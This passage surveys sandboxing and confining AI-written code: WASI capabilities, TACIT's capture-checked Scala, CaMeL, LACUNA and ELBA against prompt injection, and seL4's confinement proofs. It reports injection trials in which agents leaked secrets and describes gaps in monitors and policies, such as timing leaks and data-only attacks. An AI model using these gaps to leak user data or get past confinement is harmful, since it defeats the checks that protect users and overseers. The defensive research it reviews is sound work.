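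Versions 0.2 and 0.3 build on the component model, a layer above WebAssembly that wraps modules into components. A component declares the interfaces it needs and offers, including the type of every value that passes through them. Anyone can inspect the list of interfaces a component needs without running it. Components do not share memory, so the engine copies values between them. For example, one component could read invoices and pass the names and amounts to a second component that adds them up. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (2026), developers have also built a tool that records every call a component makes or receives and replays it later, which gives the host a log of what the guest requested. The component model is in production use but has not reached version 1.0, and browsers do not yet support it directly.

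Components can pass each other handles as well as data. Under WASI's design principles, an instance can get a handle only if another instance explicitly passes it one. This is the rule of introduction from object-capability languages. A host can also restrict an interface by putting its own component between the guest and the real interface.

### The invoice program with two handles

Suppose the host runs the invoice program as a WASI 0.1 module with two pages of memory. By convention, handles 0, 1 and 2 are for input, output and error messages, and wazero, an engine written in Go, gives the first opened folder the number 3. The host leaves the first three unconnected. It opens the invoice folder for reading as handle 3 and an empty output folder for writing as handle 4. The run then goes as follows:

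1. The guest asks to open `017.txt` in folder 3. The host checks that the path stays inside the folder, opens the file and returns a new handle, 5.
2. The guest asks the host to read from handle 5 into its memory at address 4,096. The host checks that the text will fit and copies it.
3. The guest adds the amount to its running total, closes the file and goes on to the next invoice.
4. After 40 invoices, the guest creates `summary.txt` in folder 4 and writes the result.

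The guest has no handle that gives access to the payroll. If it tries to read from handle 9, which doesn't exist, the host returns an error. If a bug makes it read four bytes at address 131,070, the guest traps and the bookkeeper gets no summary.

This arrangement is slightly less strict than the invoice reader and summary writer described earlier, because handle 4 lets the guest create any number of files in the output folder. A stricter host could leave out WASI and supply only two functions, one that returns an invoice and one that replaces the summary. Or it could give the guest no output folder and save what the guest prints. Printing carries some risk because some terminals treat certain character sequences as commands, but Wasmtime makes these sequences inert before they reach a terminal.

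### Where ambient authority comes back

WASI works as a capability system at the boundary between a component and everything outside it, but mostly not inside the component. The functions of a C program compiled to WebAssembly share one memory and one set of handle numbers, so a folder opened for one library is open to all the code in the component. An object-capability language would let the programmer give the folder to one object and withhold it from another, but in WebAssembly the programmer has to put the two pieces of code into separate components to do this.

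The latest version of WASI, 0.3, moves slightly further from the pure capability model. In version 0.2, code needed a network handle to open a connection. Version 0.3 removed that handle, and the host now grants network access to the component as a whole. This makes programs simpler to write, but any library inside a component with network access can now use the network without being passed a handle. The host can still refuse the network import or replace it with a restricted version.

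A careless host can undo much more than this. If it opens the root of the disk as the guest's folder, the guest can reach every file that the host's user can. The host can also pass on environment variables that contain passwords, or supply a function that runs any command it receives. WASI's standard package of interfaces for command-line programs covers files, environment variables, clocks, random numbers and network connections. A launcher that connects all of them to the real machine for convenience gives the guest much of the access of an ordinary user account. The list of imports can also include more than a guest needs, because standard libraries can make a component import interfaces that it never uses. The Bytecode Alliance plans to address this with optional imports.

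A host that audits access by file name can also be wrong about which file a guest read. Many existing programs expect full paths, so libraries inside the guest translate each path into a folder handle and a shorter path. *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence*, a report from June 2026, describes a guest with two opened folders whose names overlapped. The same path led to different files depending on how the guest opened it, though the guest could still reach only what the host had opened.

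### Memory errors inside the guest

The bounds check protects the host from the guest, but not one part of the guest from another. Suppose the invoice program reserves 64 bytes for a supplier's name and stores the supplier's account number directly after them. If the program copies in a longer name without checking its length, the end of the name overwrites the account number. The write does not trap, because every address it touches is below 131,072.

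Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel showed in 2020 that such errors can still be exploited in WebAssembly, some more easily than in ordinary programs. Campestrini, Zanero and Kirda (2026) list the reasons in *WADE*. An ordinary operating system can mark some memory as read-only and leave inaccessible gaps between regions, but a WebAssembly guest can write to every byte of its linear memory, including data that should never change. The layout of that memory is also predictable, whereas ordinary systems randomize theirs to make attacks harder. The check on table calls covers only a function's input and output types, so corrupted data can still redirect a call to the wrong function if the types match.

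In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison (2026) wanted to run untrusted Python inside a data-publishing tool, and had an AI system build a WebAssembly module that contains a small Python interpreter. The module includes 78 lines of AI-written C that connect the interpreter to chosen host functions. A flaw in this C code could corrupt a result without stopping the program, or call one of the approved host functions with the wrong data. Willison, who does not normally program in C, argues that the worst outcome of a fatal flaw is that the guest program stops with an error, which is about right for the host's memory but leaves out these other failures.

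A supplier who sends the invoice program a malformed file might therefore take over the guest and use its two handles. The supplier could then do only what the guest can do, but that includes writing the summary.

The simplest protection is to have the AI system write the program in a memory-safe language. WebAssembly 3.0 helps by letting languages such as Java and Kotlin keep their objects in a separate store that the engine manages. A host can also watch for strange behaviour. WADE trains a small neural network on normal runs of a program and raises an alarm when functions call each other in an unusual order. In a test on 67 vulnerable programs, it missed no attacks and had a false alarm rate of 0.42 percent. However, it is not designed to detect attacks that change only data, such as the overwritten account number.

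### Using up the host's resources

A guest can also do harm by overusing the resources it is allowed. Engines limit memory directly. To limit computation, Wasmtime offers "fuel". The host gives the guest a set amount, each operation uses some of it, and the guest stops when none is left. Willison chose a default of 20 million units but found it hard to judge what number was sensible. Fuel suits a job that ends, like the invoice summary, better than a service that must keep running.

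Neither limit covers the work that a guest causes through system interfaces. Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied this work in Wasmtime and Wasmer in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*. They first used both engines' source code to trace which operating-system functions each WASI call can lead to. (Wasmer uses an extended version of WASI.) They then ran guests that made heavy use of those calls and measured how much processor time, disk speed and network speed remained for everything else on the machine.

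In both engines, one guest with ordinary file access could reduce the disk speed available to other programs by more than 99 percent, in some tests while using less than 1 percent of the processor's time. In Wasmer, a guest could also take up most of the network connection. The test machine was a desktop computer with a mechanical hard disk, which handles competing requests slowly, so the figures might be lower on a modern server. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the disk. The operating system's kernel does part of the work without counting it against the guest, so a limit on the guest's own process doesn't cover that work.

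Yu and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Give the guest a storage area with a quota for disk space and for the number of files.
- Run the engine inside a Linux control group, which limits a program's processor time, disk traffic and network traffic. Neither engine sets this up by itself.
- Limit how often the guest may make the most expensive system calls.
- Monitor resource use from inside the kernel with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checking programs there.

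The first two remedies handle direct overuse but miss some of the work that the kernel does on the guest's behalf. The others address the problem more directly, but somebody has to decide what normal use looks like for each program, and monitoring slows the system down. Normal use is easy to define for the invoice program, which reads 40 files and writes one. A host could stop it after a few hundred file operations without risk of interrupting legitimate work.

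### Processes, containers and virtual machines

WebAssembly is one of several ways to separate a guest program from its host, and these methods differ mainly in how much the guest and host share.

| Method | What the guest has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Its memory | The kernel, and usually the user's files and network access |
| Container, such as Docker | Its memory and its own view of files, processes and networks | The kernel |
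| WebAssembly | Its linear memory and tables | The process that the engine runs in, and through it the kernel |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | Its memory and its own kernel | The software that divides up the machine |

All four also share the processor, so timing can still reveal information.

The WASI documentation page *Security* describes the sandbox as stronger than typical process isolation. That is fair about what a guest can reach by default, since a process starts with a user's full access and a WASI guest starts with none. The claim is less convincing if enforcement fails, because a WebAssembly guest usually runs inside the host's own process. A flaw in the engine may then expose everything that process holds, whereas an attacker who exploits a flaw inside a small virtual machine still has to get past another barrier. Yu and colleagues also found that the two engines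 control resources less well than Docker in some respects.

A host can combine these methods, for instance by running the engine in a container or virtual machine that holds only the invoices. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* considers small virtual machines too demanding to set up and run. It instead proposes sending AI-written Python to the user's browser, which already has a WebAssembly sandbox. The guest then runs on the user's computer rather than the company's server, and it may be able to reach whatever the web page around it can reach.

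## Can a compiler check an AI-written program's authority before it runs?

A WebAssembly host controls which files and functions a guest can reach, but not where the guest sends the data it reads. A compiler can control some of these data flows before the program runs if the AI system writes in a language whose types show which capabilities each piece of code can use.

### A leak made of two permitted actions

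Suppose the AI system that writes the invoice program runs on another company's servers. It writes some code, looks at what the code prints, and then writes more. The guest therefore needs permission to read the invoices and to print. If it prints an invoice, the text goes to the other company.

An ordinary sandbox does not stop this, because it checks each action separately and allows both. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI agent reads a private file and sends the contents to a model in the cloud. The agent needs both actions for its work, and the leak occurs only because private data passes from one to the other.

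A host could prevent the leak by splitting the job between two guests, so that the one with the invoices has no way to print, but somebody would have to plan the split for every job. Odersky and colleagues at EPFL instead have the compiler keep the two actions apart within a single program. An AI agent writes short programs in the general-purpose language Scala 3, and their system, TACIT, runs only those that pass the compiler's checks.

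### Types that list capabilities

A type specifies what kind of value the compiler is dealing with, such as a number or text. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds to the type a list of the capabilities that the value may use, called its capture set.

Suppose `f` is a capability for writing to the summary file. A function that takes some text and writes it to that file has this type:

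`String ->{f} Unit`

`String` means the function takes text, `Unit` means it returns no useful result, and `{f}` is its capture set. A function that only converts text to capitals has the type `String -> String`. Its capture set is empty, so it is pure, meaning that it can return a result but cannot write to a file, contact another computer or affect anything else.

The compiler works out most capture sets from the code and compares them with what each part of the program allows. A function can be used wherever all the capabilities in its set are allowed. The set lists everything the function might use, so a function with a network request in a branch that never runs still counts as using the network. The compiler therefore rejects some harmless programs, which allows it to give a reliable answer despite Rice's theorem.

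E and Joe-E do not record capabilities in types. According to Odersky and colleagues, those languages therefore cannot require one part of a program to be pure while the rest keeps its capabilities. TACIT depends on being able to do this.

Ordinary Scala has features, such as reflection and unchecked type conversions, that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler. TACIT compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" that forbids these features. Error reports are harder to control, because they can carry information and even a division by zero produces one. TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can protect like any other data.

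### Capabilities that end with their block

A guest that needs files calls `requestFileSystem` with a folder and a block of code. TACIT creates a capability for that folder, passes it to the block and cancels it when the block ends. The block can read the invoices and return their total, but it cannot return anything that still holds the capability, such as a function that would read another file later.

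The compiler enforces this through the type of the block's result. Code outside the block must be able to use that type, so the type cannot refer to the file-system capability, which exists only inside the block. The compiler therefore rejects any result that captures the capability. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from a block, and the compiler rejected the program because each handle captured the capability.

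Redell's forwarding object, described earlier, cuts off access at run time and leaves the guest with a useless reference. Scoped capabilities instead prevent any reference from leaving the block. The compiler usually can't tell which file a program will ask for, because the program may work out the name as it runs, so TACIT's library checks at run time that each path stays inside the folder. It similarly checks network access and external commands against each block's list of permitted hosts or commands.

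### The wrapper for secret data

When a guest reads a file from a folder that the user has marked as secret, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The guest can't take the text out. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` operation, which accepts only pure functions. `map` applies the function to the text and puts the result in a new wrapper.

Here is a line from TACIT's documentation that the compiler accepts, followed by one from an agent's program that it rejected:

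```scala
secret.map(_.trim.toUpperCase)
githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }
```

The accepted line removes spaces from the ends of a secret and converts it to capitals. Its function uses no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. The rejected line tries to print a GitHub access key. Printing requires an output capability, which the compiler labelled `x$1`, so the function has the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`, but `map` required `String -> Unit`. The compiler reported that the capability could not go into an empty capture set, and none of the program ran.

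In the invoice job, the guest could add up the amounts inside `map` and then print the wrapped total. TACIT sends printed output to both the bookkeeper's screen, which would show the total, and the AI system, which would receive only `Classified(****)`. If the job required understanding language, such as summarizing a complaint, the guest could pass the wrapped text to a second model on the bookkeeper's computer, which would return a wrapped answer.

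TACIT guarantees that a program that passes the check cannot move classified content to an unauthorized destination through the actions TACIT controls. This holds even if the model that wrote the program or the user's own request is malicious. The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, and a library of about 1,000 lines. It also requires that the local model retains no text from one request to the next. Programmers can exempt parts of the library from the safe-mode checks by marking them "assumed safe", so any mistake in those parts could break the guarantee.

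Someone also has to decide which data to wrap. The interface that Odersky and colleagues built for a travel-booking test wraps hotel reviews to keep untrusted text away from the agent, but it returns the user's passport and credit card numbers unwrapped. That may be reasonable for a test about hostile reviews, but it would be a bad choice if the aim were to hide personal data from the model's provider.

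Odersky and colleagues describe three limits of TACIT. It does not stop a program from leaking information through timing, for example by taking longer when a secret has a certain value. The compiler also can't check what an external command does once a program starts it, so the researchers recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. Finally, a program that passes every check can still give the wrong answer.

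### Did the types stop leaks?

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues set up a small software project with a folder of secrets containing access keys, a database and confidential documents. They gave an agent 12 legitimate tasks, such as summarizing a confidential incident report, and paired each task with each of 10 prompt injections, for a total of 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user's request was malicious. The user asked for secrets directly in five of these and posed as somebody entitled to them in the other six.

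Two models went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as safe if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Leaks with wrapped secrets | Leaks with plain secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 0 | 3 |
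| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed safe in 98.5 percent of trials with plain secrets, and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 percent. Neither model leaked anything when the secrets were wrapped.

This is a good result, but most of the difference comes from very few tasks. Only 13 of the 262 trials with plain secrets led to a leak, and 10 of those 13 involved the 11 malicious requests. The researchers also designed the tasks and attacks themselves, and measured the property that their types enforce. The attacks tried to get a model to reveal secrets, but once the secrets are wrapped, a leak would have to come from a flaw in the compiler or the library, and the researchers did not search for those systematically. The main reason to trust TACIT is therefore the design of its type system. The trials show that the software enforces that design against ordinary attempts,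 and that agents can still work with data they cannot see.

The agents completed the legitimate tasks at least as often with wrapped secrets as with plain ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave correct answers in 99.2 percent of the 120 trials with wrapped secrets, compared with 83.3 percent with plain secrets. For MiniMax M2.5, the figures were 90.0 percent and 88.3 percent. Hiding data is unlikely to make a model more capable. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score with plain secrets may be an artifact of the test, because the model often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

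### Can AI systems write this kind of code?

Odersky and colleagues found that agents did slightly better when they wrote typed Scala than when they called tools in the usual way, one request at a time, even though models have seen little Scala with capture checking in their training data. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, all three models they tested scored higher with Scala, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. MiniMax M2.5, for example, went from 58.4 to 61.0 percent on the airline tasks. The researchers think that clearly structured data and the compiler's error messages helped.

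On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, the same model solved 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent without it, a difference of five problems. Odersky and colleagues suggest that general programming relies more on command-line habits that fit their interface less naturally.

On τ²-bench, the compiler initially rejected between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of programs, depending on the model and the domain. The agents usually fixed a rejected program in one or two tries, and each check took less than a second. Many of the errors were unrelated to security, such as forgetting that a dollar sign has a special meaning in Scala strings.

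These results suggest that writing typed Scala does little harm to the models' performance. They are weaker evidence about the effect of secrecy, because the τ²-bench interface returns customers' records unwrapped. The AgentDojo benchmark tests that effect better and also allows a comparison with other systems.

### CaMeL tracks data while the program runs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a defence against prompt injection from Google DeepMind. It labels data at run time, whereas TACIT checks code beforehand. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

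1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter carries out the plan. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, a separate model extracts it. This model has no tools, so it cannot act on instructions in the document.
3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
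4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the system to pay an invoice. A sentence hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives it. It could still change the account number that the other model extracts. The label shows that the number came from the invoice, so a policy can block the payment. But the same policy would block legitimate payments, since genuine account numbers also come from invoices. A policy could require the bookkeeper to confirm the number, but then the job would no longer run unattended.

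CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add new actions to the plan, and that every tool call satisfies its policy. It has to trust the user's request, the interpreter, the policies and the output of some tools. TACIT, by contrast, treats both the user and the model as possible attackers. CaMeL's policies would still block some harmful calls if its planning model wrote a bad plan.

Odersky and colleagues note that CaMeL loses its labels once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not necessarily protect a system in which agents call one another.

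Because CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, a plan may be half finished when a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that runs before the plan does. It turns the plan into a diagram of every order in which the steps could happen, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. This let them check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies before running anything. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file. The early check can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network.

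### LACUNA checks each action as a gap in a program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes compile-time checking further. Zhao, Xu and Odersky also worked on TACIT. A programmer writes an ordinary Scala program and leaves gaps for a model to fill. Each gap states the task in plain language and the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if the programmer had typed it there. The code may contain gaps of its own.

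The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a program holds a balance of 100 and prompts a model for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts 50 but returns the text "remaining:" followed by the balance. Text is the wrong type, so the compiler rejects all of the code and the balance stays at 100. In a language that checks types only at run time, the program might subtract the money before the error occurred. Code that passes LACUNA's check can still fail while running and leave a job half finished.

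With capture checking on, the code in a gap can use only the capabilities available at that point. If the programmer leaves a gap where the program has a read-only file but no network access, the model's code can read the file but cannot send it over the network. LACUNA's protection depends on the compiler, the software that runs the code, and the surrounding program all being trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues stress that it also depends on how narrowly the programmer limits each gap's access. They also recommend safe mode, without which the generated code could get around the restrictions.

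Zhao and colleagues ran about 400 small test programs, some correct and some with typical errors, and the compiler handled all of them as intended. LACUNA did less well on τ²-bench. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks, while an agent calling tools in the usual way solved 90.0 percent. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, although the paper calls the results "on par". With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1 percent and the usual agent 33.2 percent. On the telephone-company tasks, the compiler rejected 89 percent of the code that Flash-Lite wrote. The rejected code could do no harm, but most of the conversations made no progress.

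### How the three systems compare on AgentDojo

AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and plants prompt injections in the material the agent reads. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system completed and the number of successful attacks out of roughly 950 attempts per model. The CaMeL figures come from its own developers.

| Domain | Model | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
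|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Banking | o4-mini | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| Office work | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Office work | o4-mini | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| Slack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Slack | o4-mini | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| Travel | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| Travel | o4-mini | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
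| Successful attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Successful attacks | o4-mini | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's. That description is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except on the travel tasks, where CaMeL completed almost none. With o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four domains, including 28.5 percentage points fewer in office work.

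TACIT's one failure was an artifact of the scoring. The agent booked the hotel the user requested, but it also quoted reviews in which an attacker recommended a different hotel, and AgentDojo counted the mention as a successful attack. LACUNA's failures may be more serious. Zhao and colleagues explain that their system does not stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task needs.

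The AgentDojo version of TACIT also seems to have been less strict than the version in the secrets test. Its functions for actions such as sending money do not list any capability the compiler could track, and the agent's instructions mention side effects inside functions passed to `map`. If agents could send money from inside `map`, the compiler was not fully enforcing purity there.

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL, with very different results:

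- Nikolaou and colleagues ran it without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Another 22 tasks failed both with CaMeL and with their own extension because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix.
- *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks without attacks. SecureClaw itself completed 59.
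- Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran the 21 Slack tasks with four newer models. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of them with its policies on and 13 to 17 with its policies off.

The Slack comparison shows most clearly how much the policies reduce performance, since the models and tasks were the same. It understates CaMeL's total performance loss, because CaMeL keeps the planning model away from untrusted text even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues also have a competing system, so they had less reason than CaMeL's developers to get the best results from CaMeL.

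### Testing the worst case

AgentDojo's attacks are becoming too easy to resist for the benchmark to distinguish good defences from bad ones. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, all four newer models resisted all 105 Slack attacks even without policies. The models could be hard to fool, or they could just be recognizing familiar attacks.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built a test that does not depend on fooling the model. Their system, ELBA, uses Haskell, a language whose types show what kinds of outside effects a program can have. The compiler ensures that an agent's program acts only through an approved library, and for the Slack tasks that library checks data labels at run time. ELBA thus combines code checking, as in TACIT, with data tracking, as in CaMeL.

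In a simpler demonstration, the types required every entry in a bibliography to come from a trusted database. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. The types ensured that the details were genuine, but not that the papers were relevant.

For the worst-case test, Zhou and colleagues changed ELBA so that whenever part of the agent read an injection, that part received the attacker's text as its only instruction. They ran 735 trials on each of the four models. Between 16 and 42 percent of the attacks succeeded with the policies off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them on. That result excludes 29 runs that the researchers reviewed and found AgentDojo had wrongly scored as successful attacks. This is stronger evidence than the secrets test because the policies had to work after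 the model was already compromised, although the researchers again designed the test for their own system. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks the models completed from 67 to 76 percent down to 40 to 48 percent.

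## What has been proved about confinement, and what do the proofs assume?

No attack got past ELBA's policies in the worst-case test, but one that the researchers did not try might still succeed. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. Such proofs exist for operating systems, programming languages, processor designs and parts of WebAssembly engines, but each covers only some of the layers that surround a guest.

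### The form of a confinement theorem

Most of these results prove some version of the claim that a guest starting with only specified capabilities cannot change anything outside a specified set, whatever sequence of actions it takes.

To put this in symbols, let *C* be the capabilities that the guest holds at the start. Let *W*(*C*) be a set of objects that the host works out from *C* before the run, by following each capability to everything it could lead to. Each action by the guest moves the system from one state to the next, so a run is a sequence *s*₀ → *s*₁ → … → *s*ₙ. If *s*(*x*) stands for the contents of object *x* in state *s*, the theorem is:

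for every run *s*₀ → … → *s*ₙ and every object *x* outside *W*(*C*), *s*ₙ(*x*) = *s*₀(*x*).

In the invoice job, *C* contains the invoice reader and the summary writer, and *W*(*C*) contains the summary file and the guest's memory. The payroll file is outside *W*(*C*), so its contents stay the same even after a million actions.

Nobody could prove this by going through all possible programs. The proof goes through the kinds of action instead, and a capability system has only a limited number of them. For each kind, it has to establish two facts:

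- The action changes nothing outside *W*(*C*).
- After the action, the guest still holds no capability that leads outside *W*(*C*).

The second fact guarantees that each action starts under the same conditions as the one before it, so the argument covers runs of any length. The guest's code determines only which actions happen and in what order, and the argument holds for every such sequence, so it applies even to code nobody has read.

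The theorem covers only changes. A guest that reads the payroll doesn't change it, so secrecy needs a separate theorem. The theorem also covers only the guest's own actions, so the host has to account for the effects of any program that acts on what the guest writes.

### EROS checked a program's capabilities before starting it

EROS was an operating system built on capabilities. In 2000, Samuel Weber and the system's lead designer, Jonathan Shapiro, published a proof of its confinement mechanism. The proof concerns Lampson's confinement problem, which is how a customer can run a developer's program on private data without the program leaking that data.

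The developer gives the program to a trusted part of EROS called a constructor, along with the capabilities that the program should start with. Before the customer runs the program, the constructor checks each of these capabilities:

1. A capability passes if it allows only reading, and if everything the program could reach through it is read-only too.
2. A capability to another constructor passes if the programs which that constructor creates are confined.
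3. Any other capability is a "hole", a possible route to the outside. The customer can accept particular holes or refuse to run the program.

If the check succeeds, the constructor starts the program, and the customer supplies whatever else the program needs, such as somewhere to write its results. The constructor never examines the program's instructions.

An ordinary read-only capability would not pass. Suppose the program can read a folder that contains a capability to write to a file the developer can see. The program could take that capability and use it to leak the data. EROS therefore had "weak" capabilities. Any capability that a program obtains through a weak one also becomes weak and read-only, however many steps it takes to reach it.

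Shapiro and Weber modeled a broad class of capability systems mathematically and proved that a program that passes the confinement check can affect only what the customer has authorized. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory describes the paper as verifying that EROS uses a correct test of confinement. The proof applies to the design. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues point out in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that nobody had formally connected the model to the EROS code, so a programming mistake could have broken confinement without contradicting the theorem.

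### seL4 and the proof that its code is correct

The seL4 project closed that gap. An operating system's kernel has full control of the processor, so a single mistake in it can undo every limit on a guest. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and NICTA, an Australian research organization, designed seL4 to be small enough to verify. It is a microkernel, so file systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Five of its six system calls require the caller to present a capability.

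The main account of the proofs is by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The team began with functional correctness, which means that the kernel does only what its specification allows. They wrote an abstract specification of what each call should do, a more detailed design, and the kernel itself in C. They then proved that everything the C code can do is something the design allows, and everything the design can do is something the specification allows:

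behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(design) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

People wrote the proofs, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Much of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every call. One invariant is that a reference inside the kernel always points to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on each other.

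If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and never mishandles a malformed request. Testing and ordinary use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began proving it correct. The proof revealed another 144, some of which could have crashed the kernel or opened security holes.

A correct kernel can still be insecure if its specification is wrong. In *Provable Security*, Klein, Murray and colleagues compared the specification of the verified kernel with the usual rules for capabilities and found two violations. One let a program add write access to a read-only capability. The other let a program change something through a read-only capability. The C code correctly implemented the specification, which allowed both. The team removed these types of access from the kernel and repaired the correctness proof in less than a week of one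 person's work.

### Proving that seL4 confines a guest

The next proofs were about security, and they have the form of the confinement theorem above. The host first writes a policy *p*, a diagram with one label for each component and arrows for the authority that components have over each other. A state *s* fits the policy if no component has more authority in *s* than *p* allows. Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about every kernel call that takes the system from *s* to *s*′:

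- Authority confinement: if *s* fits *p*, then *s*′ fits *p*.
- Integrity: if *s* fits *p*, the call changes only what *p* lets the caller change.

Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012), in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, describe integrity more plainly as the requirement that the states before and after a call be identical except for the objects the caller was allowed to modify. Together, the two theorems limit what a run of any length can do. Klein and colleagues could work on the specification instead of the C code because the correctness proof extends the result to the code.

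The policy must not give the guest complete control over a component with a different label, or let the guest pass capabilities to one. Trusted components are exempt from these conditions, but then the theorems don't limit them. In one of the team's examples, a device connects a terminal to one of two networks that must stay separate. A full copy of Linux, with millions of lines of unverified code, handles the traffic, and a small trusted program decides which network Linux can reach. The theorems limit Linux, but somebody has to verify the small program separately. In the invoice job, the guest takes the place of Linux and the launcher takes the place of the small program.

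### Proving that seL4 keeps secrets

Secrecy is harder to define because nobody can see from a single run what a program has learned, so the usual solution is to compare two runs. Suppose two computers differ only in the payroll file, which the guest isn't allowed to read. If the guest's surroundings look the same on both computers after every step, it can't have learned anything about the payroll. Write *s* ~ *t* if states *s* and *t* look the same to the guest and to any running program that is allowed to send it information. The proof had to show that if *s* ~ *t*, then the states *s*′ and *t*′ one step later also look the same to the guest.

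The kernel did not originally have this property because its scheduler, which decides what runs next, could reveal what other programs were doing. The team fixed this by giving the scheduler a fixed timetable for switching between groups of programs.

The specification also left some choices open, which can hide leaks. Suppose it allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1. A kernel that returns 0 when a certain name is in the payroll and 1 when it isn't would satisfy the specification and still reveal whether the name is there. The team therefore removed every such choice that a program could observe and repaired the correctness proof to match. That took 18.5 months of labour, almost as much as the 20.4 months they spent on the secrecy proof.

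Murray, Matichuk and colleagues present the result in *seL4* as the first complete proof of this kind for the code of a general-purpose microkernel, which is 8,830 lines of C. The proof applies only if the host turns off all interrupts except the timer, so device drivers have to keep checking for new data. The host must also prevent devices from reading or writing memory directly. The proof does not cover timing. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that maintains the proofs, the theorem covers all the storage channels inside the kernel, but it rules out leaks only through channels that the hardware model includes.

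### From C to machine code

A mistake in the compiler that turns the kernel into machine code could mean that properties proved about the C version don't hold for the program that runs. The team first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. The verified kernel crashed when compiled with it, because the scripts that assembled the final program depended on details of how the old compiler worked. The crash was easy to fix, but CompCert's proof also assumed stricter rules for using C than the kernel's code follows.

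The team checked the compiler's output instead. Their tool translates each C function and the corresponding machine code into a common form, then uses automatic solvers to check that the two do the same thing. In 2014 this worked at moderate compiler optimization for every function in the original proof except those that operate the hardware directly. Kernel calls typically took 15 to 25 percent longer at this level than with stronger optimization. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* reports that the team later extended the method to RISC-V, the first 64-bit processor design for which anyone had done this.

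The table gives the labour for each group of proofs, as Klein and colleagues counted it. Writing the kernel itself took 2.2 person-years.

| Proof | Labour in person-years | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 20.5, including 9 on reusable tools | Start-up code, handwritten assembly code, cache management |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 | Secrecy, and components trusted with wider authority |
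| Secrecy | 3.4, including changes to the kernel and specification | Timing, and hardware state missing from the model |
| Machine code | 2 | Functions that operate the hardware directly |

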